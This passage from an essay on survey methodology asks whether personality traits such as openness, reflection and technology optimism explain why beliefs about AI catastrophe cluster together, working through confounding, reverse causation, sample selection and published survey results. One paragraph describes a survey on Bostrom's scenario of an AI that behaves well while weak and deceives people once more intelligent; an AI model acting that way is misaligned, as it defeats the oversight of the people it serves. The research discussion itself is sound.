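Education is an obvious confounder because it may raise scores on reflection puzzles and openness, and it also exposes people to arguments about AI. Numeracy raises puzzle scores too, and it affects how people answer any crux that asks for a probability. People who are uncomfortable with probabilities often write 50% when they mean "I don't know", which looks like extreme pessimism on a question about extinction. In a public survey connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. If less numerate people give high percentages on every crux, reflection scores will seem to explain a cluster that comes partly from the answer format.

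Gender could similarly confound the link between reflection and worry about AI. Men tend to score higher than women on the reflection puzzles, and women tend to report more worry, so high scorers might report less worry even if reflection has no effect on it.

Confounding by politics is easier to estimate. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the gap between the two parties amounts to a correlation of about 0.24 between being a Democrat and worrying about AI. Stanovich and Toplak's open-mindedness scale correlated at 0.36 with liberalism. If both correlations held in one sample, and party stood in for liberalism, politics alone would make open-mindedness correlate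 at about 0.09 with worry about AI (0.36 × 0.24).

A variable that correlates at 0.09 with each of two cruxes would account for less than 2% of a correlation of 0.5 between them. The party gap also depends on the question, because party can make less difference when most people agree. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes concern about jobs as bipartisan. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

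A confounder therefore matters much only if it is strongly linked to both the trait and the cruxes. Profession is a stronger candidate than gender or party because it is so strongly linked to the cruxes. In Field's survey, safety researchers differed from other respondents even on statements that aren't about danger. They rated the statement that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI 3.57 on average, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry respondents. On whether some AIs may be moral patients, they averaged 4.29, about a point above the other two groups. General gloom about technology would not predict either difference. But the figures may partly reflect the outlook of the one fellowship most of these researchers came from.

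Exposure to AI safety ideas is harder to classify. A university course could make students both more open-minded and more worried about AI, which would make exposure a confounder. Curious people might seek out the arguments and become worried by them, which would make exposure a mediator between curiosity and worry. Or people might read about AI risk because they already worry, as may be true of the respondents in Field's survey who knew the technical terms.

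### A community with ready-made views

Community membership combines several of these influences. Someone who joins a group that discusses AI risk encounters answers about timing, goals, alignment and the off switch all at once. Members may then hold the same cluster of beliefs without sharing a temperament or having inferred one belief from another.

Suppose membership correlates at 0.6 with pessimism on each of two cruxes and at 0.3 with openness, and openness has no other link to the cruxes. The product rule gives the other correlations:

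- between the two cruxes: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- between openness and each crux: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

Openness then appears to account for 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032 of the 0.36 correlation between the cruxes, or 9%. If the researcher controls for membership, openness no longer correlates with either crux, so the 9% disappears. The correlation between the cruxes also disappears, because membership was its only source. If another link between the cruxes raised their correlation to 0.5, controlling for membership would leave a correlation of 0.22, and openness would account for none of it.

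The 9% is the square of the 0.3 correlation between openness and membership. The openness questionnaire in effect measures membership with a reliability of only 0.09, so the observed share follows the same rule as for any other noisy measure.

A yes-or-no question about community membership is also a problem, because it misses how much involvement varies, from reading one newsletter to working for one of the community's organizations. If the membership measure has a reliability of 0.7, controlling for it still leaves a correlation of about 0.06 between openness and each crux, and openness seems to explain about 3% of what remains of the cluster.

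These correlations don't show whether the original 9% was spurious. If openness makes people more likely to join, membership is a mediator between openness and the cruxes, and openness really does contribute 9% of the clustering. Controlling for membership would hide that contribution, although it would correctly show that openness doesn't affect the beliefs in any other way.

Membership is a confounder if something earlier causes both it and the trait. Suppose a philosophy seminar makes students more open to strange ideas, and the lecturer invites them all to the local AI risk group. Openness would then correlate with membership, even though the students would have joined without becoming more open. In that case the 9% is spurious, and controlling for membership rightly removes it.

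A researcher could learn more by testing students before any of them join the community. If future members already score higher on openness than their classmates, membership can't have caused that difference. If their scores rise after they join, the community is probably changing them. An early difference still wouldn't prove that openness led them to join, since an upbringing that encourages both openness and joining could produce the same result.

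### When beliefs about AI change the trait

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. For example, someone who comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason to stop expecting technology to make life better. Unlike content overlap, which is a fault in the questions, this is a real change in the person's general outlook, and even a flawless questionnaire would record it.

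Suppose two cruxes correlate at 0.5 because people infer one from the other, and each standard deviation of pessimism on either crux lowers technology optimism by 0.3 standard deviations. Optimism then correlates at −0.45 with each crux (−0.3 directly and −0.15 through the other crux). The product of these two correlations is 0.20, so optimism appears to account for about 40% of the correlation between the cruxes, even though it influences neither belief.

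The risk of reverse causation varies by trait. Cognitive reflection is fairly safe, because worrying about AI won't help anyone solve the bat-and-ball problem. Need for cognition is less safe, because people drawn into long arguments about AI might learn to enjoy them. Neuroticism, which ramekin proposed as a cause of pessimism, is about as vulnerable as technology optimism, since a person who expects extinction within ten years is likely to feel worried and distressed.

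Measuring the trait first helps only partly, because a person's beliefs about AI may already have changed the trait. If Renske concluded in 2021 that AI was dangerous and lost her enthusiasm for technology as a result, a researcher who gave her an optimism test in March and a crux survey in April could still mistake her low optimism for the cause of her beliefs. The researcher would need trait scores from before people had formed views on AI, perhaps from an old personality survey whose participants are still willing to answer questions.

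Measuring both traits and beliefs repeatedly is another partial remedy. *Adjusting for Baseline Measurements of the Mediators and Outcome* recommends controlling for earlier measurements of the mediator and the outcome as a first step against confounding. A trait test would then check whether optimism in one year predicts changes in crux answers by the next. But a stable trait may have had most of its influence years earlier, in which case controlling for a person's earlier beliefs would remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

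An experiment would give better evidence about reverse causation. A researcher could randomly assign people to hear a persuasive talk about AI risk or a talk on another subject, then measure their optimism about technology some weeks later. This would work only if the talk changed beliefs about AI, which Field's short readings did not clearly do. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was more effective, raising the estimates of attendees who had heard only a little about the subject by an average of 12 percentage points. But the organizers had no comparison group and asked only about AI, so nobody knows whether the audience became less optimistic about technology in general.

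### How the choice of sample changes the result

Experts are the people whose disagreement most needs explaining, but a sample of experts usually has a narrower range of traits than the public. If nearly everyone in the sample is open and reflective, those traits can't explain much of how its members differ. Statisticians call this range restriction. If u is the trait's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population, and r is the trait's correlation with a crux in the population, then:

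correlation in the sample = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

This table compares the public with a sample of experts whose trait scores vary 60% as much.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trait's correlation with each crux | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Correlation between the cruxes | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Share accounted for | 18% | 7% |
| Remaining correlation | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The trait has the same influence on beliefs in both columns. The share falls because experts differ less on the trait, so the drop doesn't show that experts reason more and rely less on temperament. The remaining correlation doesn't change, so it is the better figure for comparing two populations that differ only in their range of trait scores.

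Selection distorts results more when both the trait and the beliefs affect who is in the sample. A variable that two others both influence is a collider, and selecting people by it can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated variables. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, where a family's wealth and a child's school grades both affect how much education the child eventually gets. A study of only college graduates will therefore distort the relation between wealth and grades.

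Studying only activists can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. In a hypothetical population of 400 people, half are open and half are worried about AI, with no relation between the two, so there are 100 people with each combination. If everyone joins an AI risk group except the 100 who are neither open nor worried, all of the members who aren't open are worried, but only half of the open members are. Among the 300 members, openness and worry correlate at −0.5.

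Real groups are less strict. If 40% of the open and worried people join, 20% of those who are only open or only worried, and 5% of the rest, the correlation among members is −0.13. This would almost cancel a true positive correlation of the same size, so openness and worry would look nearly unrelated in a survey of the group. Controlling for membership in a survey of the general public also compares members with members, so it can cause the same distortion if worry leads people to join.

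The Harvard audience may illustrate this. Attendees' prior familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates before the talk, whereas in Field's survey, people who knew the technical terms were somewhat more worried. Newcomers who chose to attend a talk about human extinction were probably more anxious than newcomers in general. The median attendee already put the risk at 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers in a 2023 survey with a similar question. The Harvard attendees and Field's respondents differ in many other ways, so selection is only one possible reason for the different results.

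Recruiting from both extremes exaggerates correlations. If two groups of equal size differ by two standard deviations on each of two cruxes, the cruxes will correlate at 0.5 in the combined sample even if they are unrelated within each group. The 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came from two such extremes, one group referred through effective altruism and the other made up mostly of superforecasters. Any trait on which the groups differed would have correlated with every disputed crux, so a personality test could not have shown that personality caused the disagreement.

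Dropout also changes a sample. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually diligent or willing to spend months on a strange project. A study that tests traits should report how many people dropped out and how their trait scores compared with those of the people who stayed.

### The assumptions behind a causal claim

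A researcher who wants to go beyond correlation has to assume that no important cause is missing from the analysis. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, list four such assumptions for mediation. Suppose the claim is that openness makes people pessimistic about alignment, which then makes them pessimistic about the off switch. The assumptions are:

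- Nothing unmeasured influences both openness and pessimism about alignment.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both openness and pessimism about the off switch.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both kinds of pessimism.
- Nothing that openness itself influences goes on to influence both kinds of pessimism.

Community membership breaks the third assumption if the researcher doesn't measure it. If open people are more likely to join, it breaks the fourth even when the researcher measures it perfectly. Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues compared five methods of analysis in simulations, and all five gave biased results when they left out a variable of this kind. Schuler and colleagues warn that including such a variable as an ordinary control also biases the estimate of the direct effect, which here is any effect of openness on the off-switch belief that doesn't go through alignment.

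A simple shared-disposition claim, that the trait influences each crux, requires only the first two assumptions and the absence of reverse causation. The two cruxes can also share other causes, such as a popular book, which may explain the correlation that remains after accounting for the trait. But the first two assumptions are still hard to meet because nobody can randomly assign people a personality.

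Some researchers try to settle the direction of cause by reversing an arrow in their model and keeping whichever version gives the larger indirect effect. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) shows why this fails. In its example, the true model has X affecting Y mostly directly, with an indirect effect through M of only 0.04. Reversing the arrow between M and Y gives a false model with an indirect effect of 0.65, from X through Y to M, so a researcher who preferred the larger effect would choose the false model.

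Comparing the models' fit can't show which is right, because both reproduce the three correlations exactly. The size of an indirect effect can't show this either, because it is meaningful only if the model is right.

Cintron and Thoemmes counted how many models are equivalent in this way. If there are no hidden causes, each of the three pairs of variables can have an arrow in either direction, which gives eight combinations. Excluding the two that run in a circle leaves six. If a hidden common cause can replace any of the arrows, there are 25 models. If a pair can have both an arrow and a hidden cause, there are 109, though researchers can't estimate the additional 84 without further assumptions.

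Assumptions about timing and hidden causes shorten the list. This table applies their counts for the 25 models to a trait and two cruxes.

| What the researcher assumes | Models left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 |
| The trait came before crux A | 17 |
| The trait also came before crux B | 12 |
| Crux A also came before crux B | 8 |
| There are also no hidden common causes | 1 |

Even a researcher who is certain that the trait came first still has 12 of the 109 models to choose from. If an experimenter instead randomizes one of the three variables, only five of the 109 remain. In research on AI beliefs, an experimenter could use a persuasive talk to randomize a belief, but could not randomize a trait.

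Researchers can also easily be too confident about which variable came first. Cintron and Thoemmes discuss a 2021 study that linked the density of people's taste buds to their sensitivity to disgust, and disgust to political conservatism. Politics might affect taste bud density through habits such as smoking and drinking, since genes explain only about 40% of the differences in density. The disgust questionnaire also included items related to sex education, so conservatism could have raised the disgust scores. Cintron and Thoemmes conclude that none of the 109 models they consider can be ruled out. Openness and technology optimism are at least as easily influenced as taste bud density.

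All of these equivalent models link every pair of variables. The pure shared-disposition model links the two cruxes only through the trait, so a clear correlation between them after controlling for the trait would count against it. But even if no correlation remained, a trait such as technology optimism could still mediate the effect of one crux on the other instead of causing both.

### How strong an omitted cause would have to be

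Researchers can never measure every confounder, but they can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to overturn the result, as Frank and colleagues did for children who repeat kindergarten. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with each of two cruxes, an unmeasured confounder could explain both correlations if, for each crux, its correlation with the trait multiplied by its correlation with that crux equaled 0.2.

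| Omitted cause's correlation with the trait | Correlation it would need with each crux |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |

The researcher can then compare these figures with those for real variables. The community in the earlier example, at 0.3 and 0.6, explains almost all of the trait's correlations, but gender and party almost certainly don't come close.

A weaker omitted cause can still considerably reduce the share a trait explains, because that share depends on the product of the trait's two effects. If an omitted cause is responsible for half of the trait's correlation with each crux, the trait's true share falls by three quarters, from 8% to about 2%. It is harder for an omitted cause to explain the whole correlation between the cruxes. To produce a correlation of 0.5, it would have to correlate at 0.71 with each crux, just as a trait would. Membership,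 at 0.6, comes much closer to that than most traits do.

*The impact of individual unfair treatment on their evaluation to government performance* shows how fragile a mediation result from an attitude survey can be. The study found that people who had been treated unfairly trusted others less and, partly for that reason, rated their government lower. This indirect effect would disappear if the parts of trust and of the ratings that the measured variables don't explain had a correlation of 0.11, which a hidden cause correlated at 0.33 with each would produce. For a second indirect effect, through life satisfaction, a correlation of only 0.054 would be enough. The study describes the 0.11 result as moderately robust, which seems generous, since a general tendency to give gloomy answers could easily produce a correlation that large.

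*Three Sensitivity-Analysis Methods to Assess Unmeasured Pretreatment Confounding Bias* uses simulations to compare three ways to do the calculation, and finds with all of them that a stronger link between the mediator and the outcome is harder to explain away. Those methods are for experiments that randomize the first cause. Ding, in *Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for the Baron–Kenny Approach to Mediation with Unmeasured Confounding*, proposes one for studies that randomize nothing, which is normal for a test of traits. Readers can use these methods to work out what they would have to assume about an omitted cause to reject the result, but not to find out whether a strong omitted cause exists.

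### Comparison beliefs

A trait test can also include questions unrelated to AI. If a general disposition shapes people's answers to the cruxes, it should also shape some of their other beliefs, while a community or a fear of AI would produce a different pattern. This table gives an invented example of each useful kind of comparison belief.

| Comparison belief | Result that should worry the researcher | Likely reason |
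|---|---|---|
| "Gene-edited crops will cause serious harm" | The trait predicts this much less well than it predicts the cruxes | Reverse causation, content overlap or community membership |
| "Charities should spend most of their money abroad" | The trait predicts this as well as it predicts the cruxes | The trait is a sign of membership in effective altruism |
| "Most people prefer tea to coffee" | The trait predicts this at all | Answering habits or the choice of sample |

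Engineered pandemics would be a poor comparison topic because many effective altruists worry about those too, so a correlation between pessimism about pandemics and pessimism about AI could come from the community as easily as from temperament. Crops, dams and food additives are better topics because the community says less about them.

Comparison beliefs also allow a test that doesn't require measuring the trait, so noise in a personality questionnaire can't explain its result. A single disposition must correlate at about 0.71 with each of two cruxes to produce a correlation of 0.5 between them. If the same disposition correlates at 0.5 with pessimism about gene-edited crops, that pessimism should correlate at about 0.35 with each crux (0.71 × 0.5). If the actual correlation is 0.05, either the disposition has little to do with views on crops or it isn't the main reason the AI beliefs cluster.

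David Mathers asked for a similar check when he objected to the word "worldview". If people who distrust AI are no more suspicious of crops, dams and food additives than anyone else, whatever unites their beliefs about AI is probably specific to AI. However, a general disposition that matters only for unfamiliar dangers could produce the same result, since most people have eaten food additives for years without obvious harm. The comparison should therefore include at least one technology as new and speculative as advanced AI, such as reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet.

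## What surveys have found about these traits and AI beliefs

Researchers who study personality and opinions about AI usually ask whether people like AI, and less often whether they expect it to cause a catastrophe. Answers to the two questions are only loosely related. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 159 Americans about AI in general and about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. People who liked AI more tended to fear the singularity less, but the correlation was only −0.30, so the two attitudes share about 9% of their variation. The average respondent was slightly positive about AI (4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7) and slightly afraid of the singularity (3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5).

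A trait could therefore affect one attitude much more than the other. Someone might happily use a chatbot every day and still think a far more capable system would escape human control. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with liking AI and affects fear of the singularity only through that liking, its correlation with the fear will be −0.06 (0.2 × −0.30).

### Optimism about science and technology

The evidence on technology optimism comes from *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), which analyzes provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, with 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. Fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country. Respondents judged whether science and technology make the world better or worse, and whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the 33,803 who chose "good" or "bad" on the AI question, about 57% chose "good".

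Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine learning model to predict people's opinions about AI from the rest of the survey. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model rated the first as more likely to think AI is good 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor, and removing that question lowered the figure to 74.7%.

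Optimism was also the most consistent predictor across countries. In separate models for each country, it ranked among the top ten predictors at least some of the time in all 24 countries, and at least half the time in 20. Gender, the next most consistent, ranked in the top ten at least half the time in only five.

The size of the effect varied widely. In a group of ten mostly wealthy places that included Japan, Sweden and the United States, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI is good, after controlling for ten other measures of values and social position. In a second group of ten, which included Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, the difference was 8 points. An answer that splits people about 60 to 40 has a standard deviation of about 49 points, and dividing the two differences by that number gives correlations of roughly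 0.29 and 0.16.

In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimated effect was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. People in these four countries were the least optimistic about science on average, yet 66% of those with an opinion thought AI was good, the highest figure of the three groups. Technology optimism can't explain that difference between countries, though it helps explain differences within most of the countries surveyed.

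The question about science doesn't mention AI, but some respondents may have had AI in mind. The two questions are numbers 118 and 121 in the survey, so people probably answered them within a minute or two of each other. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the questions measure distinct judgments, because AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and control. That is a good reason to think the questions aren't interchangeable, but their content may still overlap.

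Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether broad worldviews divide people into supporters and opponents of AI. They sorted respondents into 11 profiles using 243 survey questions about values and social position, leaving out the question about AI. The share of each profile who thought AI was good ranged only from 49.1%, among "religious social traditionalists", to 62.2%, among "secular private-choice individualists". Three other religious groups were close to the top, at 60% to 61%, while the most secular and cosmopolitan group was at only 54%.

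People's profiles explained 0.7% of the variation in their opinions about AI. If profiles explained the same share of each of two cruxes, they could account for a correlation of at most 0.007 between them. This is compatible with the result for technology optimism, because each profile combines so many answers that people with the same profile can still disagree about whether science improves the world. The profile result is evidence against explaining AI beliefs by a whole set of values, but a narrower trait could still explain them.

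People can also think AI is good for humanity and still estimate a high existential risk. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases, but sees a one in twenty chance that it kills everyone, could reasonably give either answer. The survey can't show whether technology optimists think alignment is easy or trust that AI could be switched off.

### Personality and liking AI

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (*Attitudes towards AI*, 2024) gave 298 American online workers a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 12-item questionnaire about their thoughts, feelings and intentions toward AI. Between July and October 2025, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, 2026) gave 253 medical students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They scored the students' positive views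 of AI separately from their tolerance of its faults.

| Trait | Liking of AI, United States | Positive views, China | Tolerance of AI's faults, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.26 |

With samples of this size, correlations smaller than about 0.12 are not statistically significant.

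Qi and colleagues call the scale in the last column "negative attitudes", but they reversed its scoring, so a high score means that a student disagreed with criticisms of AI. More open students therefore agreed more with praise of AI and less with criticism of it. If openness made extreme outcomes of every kind easier to believe, they should have agreed more with both.

This also fits badly with the suspicion that openness made the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration more pessimistic. In the general population, curiosity about new things seems to make AI more attractive. The concerned group might still be unusually open, because people have to be interested in AI before they will read long arguments about its dangers. But surveys of medical students or online workers can't test what happens after that reading.

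Stein and colleagues published their predictions before collecting data. They expected conscientious and neurotic people to like AI less, but found no significant correlation for either trait. Together, age, gender and all five personality traits explained only 8 percentage points more of the variation in liking AI than age and gender alone.

Agreeableness is the trait most consistently linked to liking AI, although the results conflict. Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in the United Kingdom and 323 Arab participants, and found that agreeable people in both samples viewed AI more favorably. But *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreeable students were more negative than positive about AI. Agreeable people may also give more favorable ratings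 in general, in which case surveys on unrelated topics would find a similar correlation.

The findings on neuroticism are a reason for researchers to measure fear of AI separately from general liking. Neuroticism had almost no correlation with liking AI in the United States or with positive views in China, but neurotic students were clearly less tolerant of AI's faults. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that neurotic people were more afraid of AI's risks. Neuroticism may therefore matter more for beliefs about catastrophe than studies of general liking suggest, as one would expect from ramekin's argument about the adversarial collaboration.

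Openness mattered more in Rahman and colleagues' British sample, and conscientiousness more in their Arab sample. Personality overall had less influence than they expected. If a trait's effects vary from place to place, we may learn little from a trait test in one country about the belief clusters of an international research community.

### Personality and beliefs about danger

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most disagreed with statements about AI takeover, such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Agreeable people and people comfortable with technology had more favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, while neurotic and lonely people had less favorable ones. The study's abstract doesn't list openness among the traits linked to these views.

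Despite their paper's title, Guingrich and Graziano measured agreement with expressions of worry, not estimates of probability. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might worry more than someone who puts it at 20%. The personality questionnaire also had only ten items for all five traits. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, explains that the researchers had randomly chosen some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes just before the survey. A pleasant or disappointing conversation could have affected their answers.

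Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, asked 472 Serbian adults, mostly young women, whether ChatGPT is a danger to humanity, and separately measured their general opinions about AI. The strongest predictor of seeing ChatGPT as a danger was a negative attitude toward AI in general, with a standardized effect of 0.50 among women and 0.52 among men. These effects, like the ones below, control for the model's other predictors, so they aren't ordinary correlations.

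Among women, extraverts were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger (−0.17), and those who favored obedience and tradition were more likely to (0.13). Neither link was significant among men, but the sample included only about 130 men, and the researchers didn't test whether the links differed between the sexes. The final model had no direct link from openness to seeing ChatGPT as a danger. Among women, a positive attitude toward AI predicted a slightly stronger belief that ChatGPT is a danger (0.12) once the model took negative attitudes into account. Some people may see AI as powerful and therefore as both useful and threatening.

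The lack of a link to openness is weak evidence that openness doesn't matter. Jovančević and colleagues measured each personality trait with only four questions, and the reliabilities ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. With measures that noisy, a true correlation of 0.30 between a trait and belief in danger would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.23, and noise in the danger questions would shrink it further. The researchers also removed statistically insignificant links from their model, so it may leave out some weak but real ones.

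One survey of 325 people came closer to a crux by asking about deception. Respondents rated how plausible and how probable they found scenarios like the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and deceives people once it is more intelligent. The survey also measured the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), psychopathy and narcissism. Among respondents who said they knew something about machine learning, these traits were associated with beliefs about the danger of human-level AI.

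The link might depend on knowledge because people need some understanding of AI to judge whether it could deceive anyone. But a result in one subgroup is more likely to be a coincidence, especially when researchers examine several traits. In Stein and colleagues' survey, the Dark Triad traits correlated weakly with liking AI, between −0.06 and −0.12.

Stein and colleagues found a stronger correlation (−0.22) between liking AI and conspiracy mentality, the tendency to think that secret groups control important events. Conspiracy mentality still predicted how much people liked AI after they controlled for age, gender, the Big Five and the Dark Triad. It is obviously connected to the crux about whether governments and companies would respond to warning signs, because a person who distrusts institutions will expect them to fail or hide the danger. Its connection to the technical difficulty of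 alignment is much less clear, so it may explain little of the correlation between the two cruxes.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people expect the world to end soon for reasons unrelated to AI. If a general sense of impending doom influences several AI beliefs, it should also affect how people judge other threats. Matthew Billet and colleagues tested a similar idea with 1,409 American adults in *End of world beliefs are common*. Nearly one in three thought the world would end in their lifetime.

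*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that measured five parts of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine power will cause it, how much personal control people feel they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then judged one of five randomly assigned kinds of risk. People who thought the end was near rated their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism and conspiratorial thinking.

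The results suggest that a general expectation of disaster can affect judgments about several specific dangers, as the shared-disposition explanation requires. They also suggest that there is more than one such expectation. Two people who both think the end is near may disagree about whether to do anything, because one blames technology and the other expects God to bring it about. Combining all five parts into a single "doom" score would hide this difference.

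Only about 280 participants would have judged technological risks, a category that included AI, and the reported results combine all five categories. In a survey of people who study AI risk, the scale's questions would also overlap severely with questions about AI, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 20 years has to answer that the end is near and that humans will cause it.

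### Need for cognition, open-mindedness and reflection

Rahman and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI, meaning that they saw more personal and social benefits in it. This is the reverse of what one would expect if enjoying long arguments makes people pessimistic. But most people who enjoy thinking have probably never read a detailed argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they may simply find AI interesting. The result leaves open how need for cognition affects people who have read such arguments. (Jovančević and colleagues measured a trait with the same abbreviation, NFC, but theirs was need for closure, the desire for firm answers and predictability.)

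None of these surveys of AI attitudes included reflection puzzles or a scale of actively open-minded thinking. The closest comparison for open-mindedness is *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, which surveyed 613 Americans and 589 Swiss adults about genome-edited food. Participants read a short explanation of genome editing and one example, such as a disease-resistant potato. They then rated how likely they would be to sign petitions, talk to friends or demonstrate, both for and against the technology.

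The study includes all three correlations needed for the product rule. This table applies the rule to signing a petition against genome editing and to demonstrating against it.

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness and signing a petition against | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| Open-mindedness and demonstrating against | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Signing and demonstrating against | 0.73 | 0.52 |
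| Share accounted for | 14% | 10% |
| Share corrected for reliability | 19% | 15% |
| Remaining correlation (uncorrected) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Open-mindedness therefore explains a noticeable but small part of why these two answers go together. Even this may exaggerate its effect on opinions, because open-minded people in both countries were also less willing to demonstrate in favor of genome editing. In Switzerland, willingness to demonstrate for it and willingness to demonstrate against it were positively correlated (0.47), and open-mindedness accounts for 18% of that correlation, a larger share than it explains of the link between the two forms of opposition.

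Open-minded people may dislike demonstrations, or they may be less inclined to tick "very likely" for everything. Either way, part of what looks like a shared attitude toward a technology reflects how people feel about protest or how they use rating scales.

The Americans and the Swiss also differed on less demanding actions. Open-minded Americans were less willing to tell a friend about their concerns (−0.12), while open-minded Swiss were slightly more willing (0.11). Genome-edited crops are on sale in the United States but banned in Switzerland, so people in the two countries may start from different assumptions about what is normal. This supports the suspicion that open-mindedness does not always push people the same way, and that its effect depends on what they have already heard.

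### Surveys of committed communities

The general public mostly has weak opinions about alignment, so surveys of people who have thought about AI risk for years may be more informative. The 2018 Effective Altruism Survey measured need for cognition among about 1,500 respondents. Their scores were high but only weakly related to which causes they considered most important, such as reducing AI risk or global poverty.

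Range restriction could have weakened these links, but the survey is still evidence that need for cognition differs little between effective altruists who prioritize AI and those who prioritize something else. It can't show whether the trait helps explain why people join the movement. Choosing a cause also depends on moral views, such as how much future generations matter, and on whether a person thinks their work would help.

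AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. The best predictor of their views on pausing AI development was the "liberty" moral foundation, which measures how much people object to domination and coercion.

Two researchers who agree on every crux could still disagree about a policy such as a pause because one of them dislikes government bans. The liberty measure could therefore predict opinions about a pause even if valuing liberty doesn't affect beliefs about whether AI will have goals or how hard alignment is. Picking the best predictor from a list also tends to exaggerate its strength, since the top result is usually partly due to chance. A second survey would need to confirm the result.

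### The largest share these traits could explain

The product rule gives a rough limit on how much of a belief cluster these traits could explain. A reasonable figure for the correlation between two AI beliefs is 0.51, which Coelho and colleagues found between fear of the singularity and the expectation that it would have harmful consequences, such as more loneliness. The table assumes that a trait correlates with each of two beliefs about danger as strongly as it does with general opinions about AI.

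| Trait | Source | Size of correlation with opinions about AI | Product | Share of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Stein and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Agreeableness | Stein and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Technology optimism | Flanders and Nungsari, mostly wealthy group | 0.29 | 0.08 | 16% |
| Openness | Qi and colleagues, positive views | 0.37 | 0.14 | 27% |

The figure for technology optimism comes from a single question, so measurement noise could make it too low. If the question has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected share is about a third. Any overlap in content between this question and those about AI beliefs would instead make the figure too high.

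Several traits together can explain more of a correlation than a single trait can. In Qi and colleagues' data, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness jointly account for a correlation of about 0.20 between positive views of AI and tolerance of its faults. This figure comes from multiplying each trait's regression weight for positive views by its correlation with tolerance, then adding the results. It would be about 40% of a correlation of 0.51. This is the most favorable result for the shared-disposition explanation in any of these surveys.

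Traits will probably explain less in a test of cruxes than they did in Qi and colleagues' study. Both of that study's attitude scales measure whether students approve of AI, and students answered everything in one sitting. The researchers also chose which traits to keep by how well they predicted attitudes in the same 253 students, which tends to overstate the traits' effects. The American data suggest a lower maximum. The Big Five added 8 percentage points to the explained variation in liking AI. If they explained 8% of each of two cruxes, they could account for at most 0.08 of the 0.51 correlation, or 16%.

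All of these figures use correlations from one group of people to explain beliefs in another. Coelho and colleagues' survey allows the calculation within one sample, although they didn't measure the Big Five. The table shows how much of the correlation between fear of the singularity and expected harms disappears after controlling for four other answers.

| Variable | Correlation with fear | Correlation with expected harms | Share accounted for | Remaining correlation |
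|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programming skills | 0.14 | 0.16 | 4% | 0.50 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | 0.21 | 6% | 0.50 |
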